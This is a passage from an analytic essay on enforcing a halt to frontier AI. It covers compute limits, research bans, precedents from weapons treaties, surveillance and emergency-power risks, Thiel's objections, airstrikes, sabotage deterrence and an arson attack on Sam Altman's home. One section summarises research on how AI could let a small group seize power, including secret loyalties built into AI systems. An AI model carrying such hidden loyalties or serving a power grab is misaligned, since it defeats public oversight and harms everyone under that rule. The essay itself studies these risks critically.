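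None of these bills is close to becoming law. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the British government won't support Sobel's bill. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive his in January. The bills show that legislators can write a ban without ordering surveillance of the whole population, but not that such a ban would work for long, because each country can enforce it only within its own jurisdiction.

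### How long a fixed limit would last

How long a limit on compute remains useful depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, it falls by a factor of k after

log(k) / log(g) years

Suppose that training a dangerous system today would take 10^27 FLOP. That is a thousand times the treaty's upper limit and a hundred thousand times the threshold for inspection. The table shows how long these margins would last, and how soon one H100 could do what 16 can do now.

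| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Dangerous system fits under 10^24 FLOP | It fits under 10^22 FLOP | One H100 does the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 years | 10.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 6 times | 3.9 years | 6.4 years | 1.5 years |
| 16 times | 2.5 years | 4.2 years | 1.0 year |
| 60 times | 1.7 years | 2.8 years | 0.7 years |

Only the first rate is an estimate, which Scher and colleagues take from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. The other rates are hypothetical and show how quickly the limit would fail if progress were faster. Barnett cites a slightly lower estimate for computer vision, in which the necessary compute halves every nine months. At that rate, a thousandfold fall would take about seven and a half years.

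Governments could keep lowering the limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, proposes that member states meet at least once a year to review the limit, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Yearly reviews could keep up with a threefold annual fall in the compute needed for a given capability, but each reduction in the limit would bring more people under surveillance. To give the same protection, the registration threshold would have to fall from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years, and after that inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

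Falling hardware prices make a halt harder to enforce. Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, continued progress at that rate would return them to their old price in seven to ten years.

So Barnett is right that if governments fixed a compute limit and allowed everything else to continue, they would eventually have to either abandon the halt or monitor nearly everyone who owns a computer.

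### Why the drafters would restrict research

The draft treaty is meant to avoid this choice by keeping AI expensive. It would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as methods for spreading a training run across many small sites. It would also restrict work on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

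Sudden advances are another reason for these restrictions, besides steady progress. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Another discovery like this could make the limits obsolete before governments had time to react. Somebody might also invent a form of AI that needs so few chips that no limit on compute would help.

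This is the most intrusive part of the treaty, because it restricts what people may tell each other. Governments would have to stop their citizens from funding, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited research. A computer scientist could commit a crime by giving a lecture, even without any unusual hardware. If delay seemed dangerous, the head of the technical body could immediately widen the restrictions to cover more research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it.

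How many people a halt would affect depends on how broadly governments apply it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Perhaps a million work for the most important hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions know the basics of AI. A government could easily interview 5,000 people, but tracking tens of millions would require something much closer to the police state that Barnett describes.

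A ban on publishing AI research might also be unconstitutional in the United States. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether this rule violates the right to free speech. A ban on publishing AI research would raise the same question about a much larger and more open field.

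A halt would slow AI progress even if some people disobeyed it. Investors would have little reason to fund work that nobody could legally use, and many talented researchers would move to other fields. People who continued in secret couldn't run large experiments or learn much from each other. Barnett objects that better algorithms come mostly from small-scale work, which is hard to stop. But much of that work depends on open publication and well-paid jobs, and a halt would reduce both.

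Suppose the compute needed to reach a given AI capability normally falls threefold each year. Over ten years it would fall by a factor of about 59,000, or about 240 if a halt made progress half as fast. If a halt made progress a quarter as fast, a thousandfold fall would take 25 years instead of six. But if the compute needed normally fell sixtyfold each year, a thousandfold fall would take less than seven years even at a quarter of the speed. Nobody knows how much a halt would slow research, and the size of that slowdown matters at least as much as the current rate of progress.

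Restricting research less now would therefore mean watching more people later. Limits on chips alone might be enough for a halt of two or three years, if progress is near the lower estimate and the limit starts well below the danger level. A halt of several decades would almost certainly need restrictions on research too, but someone can support the shorter halt without supporting the longer one.

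### How well earlier bans have worked

The control of nuclear weapons is the most encouraging precedent. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975, unless efforts to prevent this succeeded. Today there are nine. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 has 191 parties, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities with the help of about 1,400 cameras. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons without putting the public under surveillance. The treaty is not the only reason so few countries have them, since many that could have built a bomb had an ally to protect them.

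Like nuclear weapons, frontier AI needs rare equipment, large sites and a lot of money. But the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls threefold each year, while the uranium needed for a bomb doesn't shrink at anything like that rate. Nuclear weapons also spread despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel built them without ever signing it, and North Korea signed but later built a bomb. The world has survived these failures because countries with nuclear weapons can deter each other from using them. If one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, an AI halt that failed as often as the treaty has wouldn't be good enough. The most powerful countries would also have to give up more under a halt, because the treaty let them keep their nuclear weapons, whereas a halt would require them to stop their own AI development.

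The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how hard it is to enforce a ban without inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly continued to develop biological weapons on a huge scale. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the convention had no inspectors to check their claim.

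The draft AI treaty does provide for inspectors, and a large data centre is easier to find than a microbiology laboratory. But the ban on AI research has the same weakness as the convention. A small team working on algorithms needs little equipment and can claim to be doing harmless work. A government that wanted to cheat could protect such a team from the police, and might use its veto to keep foreign inspectors away.

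Bans on human cloning have lasted for decades with little policing. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, even though scientists can clone other mammals. However, few people want a clone and most find the idea repugnant, whereas a more capable AI could be worth a fortune. A related taboo has already been broken once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth. China imprisoned him, and the taboo survived. Society can tolerate an occasional breach of that kind, but it might not be able to tolerate even one that creates a superintelligence.

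Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied technologies that people chose not to develop, thinks that ordinary regulation can stifle a whole field. His main example is nuclear power in the United States. Regulators kept adding requirements until new plants became too expensive, and the country built almost no new reactors for 45 years after 1978. This did not require a war, an economic collapse or a police state, and the rest of the economy continued to grow. Heninger adds that most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities, and that if regulation destroys one of these centres, the work usually doesn't just move to another country.

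Regulation was only one reason reactor building stopped. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than expected, and coal and gas were often cheaper. Other countries, especially France and later China, continued to build reactors. Those reactors did no harm to a country that had stopped building its own, whereas a superintelligence built anywhere could threaten everyone. AI is also easier to copy than a power station, and researchers can work on it from anywhere with an internet connection. Heninger acknowledges these last two differences, but points out that AI chips come from a few companies and that governments can prosecute people where they live as well as where they work.

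Most of Heninger's examples have lasted about 50 years. Barnett accepts that existing institutions might be able to stop AI for that long by steadily tightening regulation, but thinks a pause of a thousand years would require something more drastic. Heninger doubts that a police state would last a thousand years either. Every generation would have to persuade the next that the system was worth keeping, and he thinks people are more likely to keep an institution they believe in than one that relies on force.

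## What surveillance and emergency powers could cost

If Heninger is right that no police state could last a thousand years, people could eventually recover even from a halt that went badly wrong. But a tyranny that never ended would itself be an existential risk, and a measure that led to one could do as much damage as the AI it targeted.

Bostrom has counted a repressive world government among the existential risks since 2002, when he introduced the term. His list also included badly designed superintelligence, and he suggested that a small group could establish such a government if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals.

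### Why past tyrannies ended, and why a world state might not

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined how long such a regime could last. He uses "totalitarian" for governments that try to remake how people think and live rather than merely hold on to power. He cites estimates that the Soviet Union killed about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Maoist China 65 million. But the Nazis ruled for less than thirteen years, and the Soviet and Chinese governments became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died.

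Caplan thinks this was partly luck. The Nazis fell only because they lost a war that Hitler need not have started. The Communist governments were very secure even while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, so the failure of their policies doesn't explain why they changed. They changed because new leaders were unwilling to go on accepting the harm. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let peasants farm for themselves, and Gorbachev began moderate reforms that he then couldn't control.

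Caplan argues that these leaders had lost faith in the system largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can shut out the rest of the world, as North Korea does, but then it falls behind, and its neighbours may become strong enough to overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world state would have no neighbours, so its officials would have nothing to compare it with, and it could stagnate for centuries without anyone overtaking it.

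Surveillance plays a small part in this account, because the main threat to these regimes came from sceptics inside the ruling party rather than from the dissidents whom better cameras would catch. Caplan therefore worries more about technologies that would solve the problem of succession, such as brain scans that expose disloyal officials, or drugs that let a dictator live for centuries. Some of this is no longer pure speculation. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* recommends an interview about neurotechnology that courts and employers already use. By the same reasoning, Bostrom's freedom tags would do most to prolong a tyranny if officials had to wear them too.

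AI could solve the succession problem more thoroughly. In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that a regime with human-level AI could store its values digitally, keep enough copies to correct any errors, and have AIs enforce those values for millions of years. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how a small group could use AI to seize power. A leader who replaced soldiers, police and officials with loyal AIs would not have to worry about anyone refusing orders. Davidson and his coauthors also warn that somebody could secretly build loyalty to themselves into AIs that an army or a government later adopts. People could seize and keep power in these ways without a world government or an emergency law.

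### What probability anyone can put on it

Caplan gives his own probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He also says how it would change under different assumptions:

| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
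| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents are free to use it as they like | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

In his 2008 summary of the chapter for Econlib, Caplan wrote that such a government is "probably more likely than most people think". He acknowledges that his estimate involves guesswork, because history offers few totalitarian states to learn from and he counts the collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one observation. His 5% is therefore a judgement like Hinton's estimates of the risk from AI, though it covers a much longer period.

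The differences between Caplan's figures are more useful than the figures themselves. He thinks a lasting tyranny is 250 times as likely if all countries merge as if their number holds steady. If a halt raised the chance of a single world state by one percentage point, then on his numbers it would add about a quarter of a point to the risk of a lasting tyranny. For that added risk to match the 5% chance of a separate disaster in the worked example, the halt would have to raise the chance of a world state by about 20 points. A treaty that leaves countries independent looks fairly safe by this measure, unlike a world authority with its own army.

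This calculation probably makes some measures look safer than they are. Caplan's 25% is an average over every kind of world state, including mild ones, and a state that grew out of a surveillance system might be much more likely to turn tyrannical. He also leaves out tyrannies that last only a century or two. And he wrote before AI had made much progress. Bostrom suggested in a 2006 paper that a country might use an AI breakthrough to subjugate the rest, but Caplan thought modern communications would spread the breakthrough to other countries too quickly for that. Anyone who finds Davidson's argument convincing should probably put the risk higher than 0.1%, even if no country ever disappears.

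In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom also suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement does. Caplan answered that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, but he worried about what it might become later, when no free country would be left outside it.

They may also disagree about how bad the outcome would be. Caplan wonders whether an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction. The worked example counts it as 0.8 on a scale where extinction counts as 1. If it counted as 1.5, the drastic measure would beat doing nothing only if p were above about 27%, rather than 15%.

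### What happens to democracies under emergency powers

A world state is a distant prospect, but governments already gain unusual powers in a crisis. About 90% of the world's constitutions include provisions for declaring a state of emergency, according to the economic study *State of Emergency* (2024), and governments use these provisions often.

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) compared sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. An earlier draft, *When Democracy has a Fever*, put the figure at 59%, which suggests that the result depends somewhat on the method of analysis. The 75% is a relative increase, so if 4% of democracies eroded in an ordinary year, 7% would erode in a year of emergency.

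The comparison also doesn't prove that emergency powers cause the erosion. Good Authority, which published a summary of the research, says that emergencies "coincide" with democratic decline. A war or an economic collapse can lead to an emergency and also weaken a democracy in other ways. A leader who already wants to rule without limits also has a reason to declare an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney accounted for factors such as economic development, but they couldn't measure a leader's intentions.

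Emergency powers can damage democracy, though legislatures and courts sometimes stop this. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* examines South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, and finds a clear link between emergencies and the dismantling of democracy. But when South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, the legislature voted it down within hours, and the courts later ruled against him. The Recursive contrasts this with El Salvador, where President Nayib Bukele declared an emergency over gang violence in March 2022. The authorities have extended it repeatedly, while efforts to abolish presidential term limits have advanced.

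In *Permanent Emergency*, Johnson argues that emergencies often outlast the crises that led to them, and blames the design of constitutions more than a lack of political courage. Egypt lived under emergency law almost continuously from 1981 to 2012. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades, but mainly to keep sanctions in place, and most Americans never noticed. The word "often" does not give a rate, and the American case shows that a long emergency is not always harsh.

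The O'Neill Institute at Georgetown University recommends expiry dates for emergency powers, because an extension may then need the consent of another branch of government. El Salvador's state of emergency expires after thirty days, but the president's party controls the legislature, which keeps renewing it. The British bill against superintelligence relies on a similar safeguard for its emergency orders, and that safeguard would work only if Parliament were willing to let the orders lapse.

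A ban on large training runs would also differ from a state of emergency, because it would restrict companies under an ordinary law without letting a president rule by decree or lock up opponents. The studies of emergency powers are therefore a better guide to what a frightened government might do after an AI disaster than to what a treaty would do beforehand.

### What bulk telephone records contributed

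Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Security Agency began collecting records of nearly all calls that certain American telephone companies handled. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, leaked documents about it.

Analysts could search the database for a number only if an official had found reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. They could then look at everyone who had been in contact with that number, those people's contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each person had 100 contacts and no two people shared any, one suspicious number would lead to a million people.

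The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to secret files, investigated whether the programme had done any good. Its chairman presented the findings to Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014). The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Mostly, the records duplicated what the FBI already knew or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection.

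The board found no sign that officials had abused the records for political ends, and blamed their breaches of the rules on the programme's complexity. But it concluded that the law did not authorise the programme, and that the loss of privacy outweighed the modest benefits. Three of the five members recommended ending it.

The other two members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed. Brand argued that the programme's usefulness might not be fully apparent until another large plot, when a quick search of old records could be critical. This resembles Bostrom's argument for building a surveillance system before anyone draws a black ball. No number of quiet years could refute such an argument, so a government could use it to keep any programme indefinitely. But Brand said the government should adopt a less intrusive alternative if it could find an adequate one.

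A year after the report, the government still had not followed the board's advice to end the programme (Common Dreams, 2015). Congress then replaced it with a narrower one, which did little better. According to Setzer (2020), the new programme led to one significant investigation between 2015 and 2019. Of 15 intelligence reports that cited the call records, only two gave the FBI information it didn't already have. After one, the FBI checked a person and took no further action. After the other, it opened a foreign intelligence investigation.

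These findings don't show that all surveillance is useless. Telephone records are a poor way to find a plot whose members avoid the telephone, whereas cameras on everyone's chests would record far more. A data centre is also much easier to find than a terrorist. But the telephone programme ran for over a decade, under court supervision for much of that time, before an outside body showed how little it had achieved. A government that proposes to watch everyone to prevent extinction should have to show that the surveillance works, but the secrecy such systems usually require makes this hard to check.

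### How fear changed people's minds in the pandemic

Voters may willingly accept such powers if they are frightened enough. Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, using two large online surveys conducted during the COVID-19 pandemic. One collected about 535,000 responses from 13 countries between March 2020 and January 2021. The other covered 13,352 people in seven countries, including China, in the spring of 2020. In a typical question, people rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that they were willing to sacrifice their own rights and freedoms during a crisis like this one to protect the health of society. Answers above 5 counted as willing.

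At the start of the pandemic, an average of 77% of people were willing to give up some civil liberties, ranging from 42% in Japan to 83% in China. People with less money or education were less willing than others in their country, and black Americans were less willing than white Americans. In an earlier version of the study, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) reported that people who had lived under communist regimes were also less willing.

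Frightened people were more willing to give up rights, but this alone doesn't show that fear was the reason. Alsan and colleagues therefore looked at what happened when deaths rose in a person's region, after allowing for the week, the region and the strictness of local rules. They estimated that an increase in fear of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much people differ, had these effects:

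- Willingness to give up one's own rights rose by 10.5 percentage points.
- Willingness to relax privacy protections rose by 12.9 points.
- Willingness to let the government control the media rose by 17.4 points.

Alsan and colleagues also ran an experiment in which half the participants outside China saw pictures of overwhelmed hospitals and an explanation of how quickly infections multiply. They used the extra fear this produced to estimate that fear raised willingness to give up one's own rights by 16 points and support for relaxing democratic procedures by about 14. They also asked participants how many lives a policy would have to save, out of every 100 that would otherwise be lost, before they would support it. People who had not seen the material wanted 55 saved before the government could track everyone's phone, and fear lowered that number by about 14.

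Alsan and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in fear had an overall effect equal to 68–83% of the gap in willingness between the average American and the average Chinese citizen.

This is good evidence that fear pushes people towards giving up liberties, at least while they face the danger. It is weaker evidence about AI. The questions concerned a visible disease and a crisis that most people expected to end, whereas people have only read about the danger from superintelligence. The surveys included few very poor people. The experiment measured opinions minutes after people saw the material, so we can't tell how long the effect lasted. Participants became more interested in a contact-tracing app, but they only had to ask for a link, which is easier than letting a government track them.

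The results don't show that people were irrational, either. Someone who learns that a disease is more dangerous than they thought has a reason to accept stricter rules. Alsan and colleagues didn't try to separate people who had changed their view of the danger from people who had come to care less about their rights.

Information can also make people more protective of their rights. In another experiment, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023), in *The Health of Democracies during the Pandemic*, told some of 8,206 people in five Western democracies how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain the virus. These people became less willing to give up rights and more worried that they would not regain them, but their support for democratic procedures in general didn't rise. Someone who wants to warn the public about AI without encouraging tyranny could therefore also describe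 the dangers of the remedies.

### How a drastic measure could raise the risk it targets

Besides causing a separate disaster, a measure against AI could make an AI disaster more likely, for example by driving research into secret programmes that take less care. Suppose that without a ban there is a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligence within a decade, and a 20% chance that it kills everyone if they do. The total risk is 10%. Suppose also that a ban lowers the chance that anyone builds it to 20%, but the remaining developers work in secret, skip safety tests and can't ask outsiders for advice, so the chance that it kills everyone if they build it rises to 60%. The ban has therefore raised the total risk to 12%.

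With these numbers, a ban backfires if it makes each attempt more than 2.5 times as dangerous. The danger can't rise that much for someone who thinks superintelligence is 90% likely to kill everyone. Even if every secret project were certain to end in disaster, the ban would lower the total risk from 45% to 20%. So the argument about secrecy should trouble people with moderate estimates, but it has little force against Yudkowsky.

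Secrecy has made other technologies more dangerous. Soviet officials kept quiet about a serious accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975, so the operators of the same type of reactor at Chernobyl could not learn from it before their own accident in 1986. In totalitarian states more generally, Caplan writes, people are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But Caplan adds that such states can be very effective against a danger their leaders take seriously, citing how quickly Stalin got the atomic bomb. An authoritarian government might therefore be better than a democracy at enforcing a halt, but it might also be faster at building a superintelligence in secret.

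Enforcement could also put too much power in a few hands. Inspectors can keep track of uranium without watching the people who use electricity. AI chips are harder to control this way because companies use them directly, for many harmless purposes, and an inspector often has to learn something about the work to know whether it is allowed. A would-be dictator would have much to gain from taking over an agency that could examine all this work and shut any of it down. *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp's critique of research on existential risk, asks that field to make its judgements more democratic and to state its moral assumptions openly. It seems reasonable to ask the same of anyone who would run such an agency.

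Surveillance can destroy trust that safety depends on. Medine told Congress that people in sensitive work, including whistleblowers and journalists' sources, have less reason to expect confidentiality if the government keeps a record of every call. The draft treaty for a halt relies on whistleblowers to expose secret AI projects, and heavy surveillance of researchers might silence them. Countries can also lose trust in each other. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi military. Iraq had made this accusation for years, and other countries that let inspectors in have since had to consider the risk of spying.

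How much these arguments count against a measure depends on its details. Open inspections by several countries would encourage less secrecy than a ban that one government enforced through its spies. An agency that could only count chips would be less useful to a dictator than one that could read every customer's files.

### Thiel's claim that fear of catastrophe brings tyranny

The investor Peter Thiel has used the danger of tyranny to argue against people who warn about AI. In an interview with the Hoover Institution in October 2024, he discussed two old novels in which the Antichrist, the deceiver whom Christians expect before the end of the world, comes to rule the Earth. Neither novel convincingly explains how. Thiel thinks the invention of nuclear weapons has supplied the explanation. If the Antichrist came to power today, Thiel said, "it would be by talking about Armageddon all the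 time".

Thiel thinks people would never choose a world surveillance state for its own sake, but might if they were frightened enough of the alternative. He cites a 1946 film about atomic energy whose slogan, "one world or none", leaves only one choice, since nobody wants no world. He prefers the phrase "Antichrist or Armageddon", because both options sound bad and people will look for a third. He compares a world state to East Germany with no escape, and thinks that stopping people from programming a dangerous AI would mean monitoring "every keystroke everywhere". He accepts that some technologies are dangerous, but expects a society that gives up on growth to become poorer, nastier and more totalitarian.

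Caplan had made a similar argument in 2008 without the theology. He feared that exaggerated worries about doomsday would be used to justify a world government, which might then become totalitarian. But he also wrote that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. The size of the danger therefore matters. Thiel says that people should be "way more worried" about the Antichrist than about Armageddon because nobody is worried about the Antichrist. Neglect may be a reason to study a danger, but it doesn't make the danger more likely or more serious. The neglect is also less complete than Thiel suggests. Bostrom, whose work he cites as an example of the problem, had been warning about a repressive world government for over twenty years.

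The pandemic surveys support part of Thiel's argument, because fear made people more willing to give up liberties. The history of nuclear weapons counts against the rest. Fear of nuclear war was intense and well founded for decades, and many eminent people said that only a world government could prevent it. Yet Stalin rejected the Baruch plan, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193 without governing any of them. The fear led instead to treaties, inspections and a hotline between Washington and Moscow, which are the kind of third way Thiel says he wants.

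Thiel has since made the argument more pointed in an essay for the religious magazine *First Things*, written with Sam Wolfe. The essay portrays the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who speaks of safety and global coordination, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*. It casts climate activists and AI safety researchers, including Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky, as the Antichrist's unwitting "legionnaires".

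Lichtenberg replies that this figure looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel. Thiel has backed dozens of AI companies and cofounded Palantir, which sells data analysis and surveillance software to governments, so he stands to gain if the public sees regulation as sinister. Lichtenberg doesn't accuse him of insincerity and notes that he has studied these questions for a long time. A financial interest also wouldn't make Thiel's argument wrong.

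Lichtenberg's better objection is that the argument shuts down debate. If everyone who regulates AI is helping the Antichrist, there is no point in asking whether a particular rule is well designed. But a requirement to report accidents gives a government far less power than permission to read every keystroke, and only the power to read keystrokes would be much use to a tyrant.

Thiel's argument also leaves out what tyrants could do with unregulated AI. A private company could sell the loyal AIs that Davidson and his coauthors describe to a president, or keep them for itself. Caplan advised leaving individuals free to use other new technologies while keeping governments under heavy scrutiny. Applied to AI, his advice would favour strict rules on how police, armies and intelligence agencies use it, and those rules would apply to some of Palantir's customers.

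A worldwide halt, if it worked, would keep these systems from everyone, including dictators. But a halt that exempted one government's secret project would be far more dangerous, because that government might end up with the only AI capable of replacing its soldiers.

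## Whether the risk justifies force: airstrikes and private violence

If a halt has to bind every government, somebody has to decide what to do about a government that refuses. Yudkowsky gave his answer in *TIME* in March 2023, days after an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. He thought six months was far too short, because learning to make superintelligence safe could easily take thirty years or more.

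He proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the compute used for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. States should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement was building a cluster. He also wanted governments to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and nuclear powers to accept some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

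Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, restates the proposal and refers readers to his institute's draft treaty for the rules on chips and data centres. His example of a rogue state is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he says, the United States and China should tell it to shut the site down or they will destroy it with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but he thinks fear of one should not prevent the strike.

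He complains that opponents misquote him as calling for "bombing" or even "nuking" data centres. He has a point, since he never proposed a nuclear strike, and he meant that states should enforce a ban already in place, not that individuals should carry out attacks. But people who object to the risk of nuclear war haven't misread him, because he stated that risk himself in 2023 and the North Korean example still includes it.

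### What could go wrong with a strike

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and this threat is aimed partly at states that have not joined. The United Nations Charter allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the approval of the Security Council. Lawyers disagree about how early a state may act in self-defence, but a half-built data centre is far from being an armed attack. Bombing one would probably be illegal without the Council's approval, which any of its five permanent members could veto.

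Yudkowsky would reply that a superintelligence built in one country kills people in all the others, so its neighbours can't leave that country alone. This is a serious argument for putting pressure on a state that stays outside the halt, but that state still hasn't consented, and the threat of force would fall mainly on weak countries. Nobody is going to bomb a data centre in Virginia to make the United States comply, so the largest AI powers would have to agree to the halt for other reasons.

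A strike could also start a war. Israel's attacks on an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007 did not, but neither country had nuclear weapons. The attack on Iraq may not have helped, since the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Saddam Hussein responded with a much more determined secret programme to build a bomb. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors. Strikes meant to enforce a halt on AI development could likewise end the inspections that the halt relies on.

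Suppose a strike on a nuclear power has a 5% chance of leading to a full nuclear exchange. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. That is about 60% of everyone now alive, so in expected deaths, a 5% chance of such a war is about as bad as a 3% chance of extinction. By this measure, the strike is worth the risk only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than three percentage points.

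Whether the risk justifies an airstrike depends on the particular data centre. Someone who thinks superintelligence is 90% likely to kill everyone should oppose striking a site with a 2% chance of producing one, because the strike would lower the risk of extinction by only 1.8 percentage points. If the site has a 10% chance, the strike would lower the risk by 9 points, and they should favour it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is only 20% likely to kill everyone should still oppose that strike, because it would lower the risk by only 2 points.

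These numbers are made up and leave out considerations on both sides. If one country defied the halt and got away with it, others might follow, which would make the strike more valuable. But the strike would be less valuable if somebody had already copied the model to another site. If future generations count, a war that leaves survivors is much less bad than extinction, which makes Yudkowsky's ranking of the two dangers easier to defend. A government would still need to estimate how likely a particular strike is to start the war.

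Supporters of the policy have to defend actually carrying out the strike, including the risk of war. Yudkowsky hopes that stating the threat plainly would make a strike unnecessary. He mentions a historical view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he took Britain's polite diplomatic warnings for weakness. But a threat deters only if the other side believes it, and a government that was bluffing might have its bluff called. North Korea would have good reason to doubt a threat from leaders who were themselves unsure that superintelligence was dangerous.

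### Deterrence by sabotage

In the March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to use threats without a global ban. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival trying to dominate the world through AI would sabotage the attempt, because the rival's superintelligence would endanger it whether or not the rival kept control. If every great power expected such sabotage, none would gain by racing.

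The sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and escalate to physical attacks on data centres if those failed. Hendrycks and his coauthors think great powers are already roughly in this position. To make it more stable, they recommend that states make clear what would provoke them, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see more of what they are doing. They are sceptical of a moratorium because it would be hard to verify and enforce.

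This plan requires less agreement than Yudkowsky's, because a government can fear a rival with a decisive military advantage without believing that AI could cause human extinction. It also permits AI development that rivals don't find threatening, whereas his treaty would forbid all large training runs.

Its critics, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford and several analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can retaliate afterwards. A saboteur would have to act before the rival succeeded, relying on what its spies could learn about software inside a guarded building. It might attack too late or hit a harmless project. Sabotage might also gain only a few months if the rival had kept copies of the model. Each side would also have a reason to hide or fortify its data centres,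 which would make the other more nervous and more inclined to strike early.

Some vagueness is tolerable, since Cold War leaders didn't know exactly what would provoke a nuclear response, but they did know what a nuclear explosion was. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who helped draft its treaty, has argued that the trigger for sabotage must come well before superintelligence and be something that rivals can see. Breaching a limit on large clusters would meet that description, and countries could check for breaches more safely through inspections than espionage. Deterrence would then look more like a way to enforce a treaty than a replacement for one.

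### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to a gate and hurt nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, later that morning outside OpenAI's headquarters, where security staff said he had threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

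FBI agent Villalobos (2026) writes in *Criminal Complaint* that the defendant was carrying a document about AI and "our impending extinction". In it, the defendant allegedly stated that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of other people who run or invest in AI companies. He allegedly wrote that if he was going to advocate for others to kill, he had to lead by example.

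Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes incendiary devices. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), prosecutor Craig Missakian says he will treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence shows it was meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

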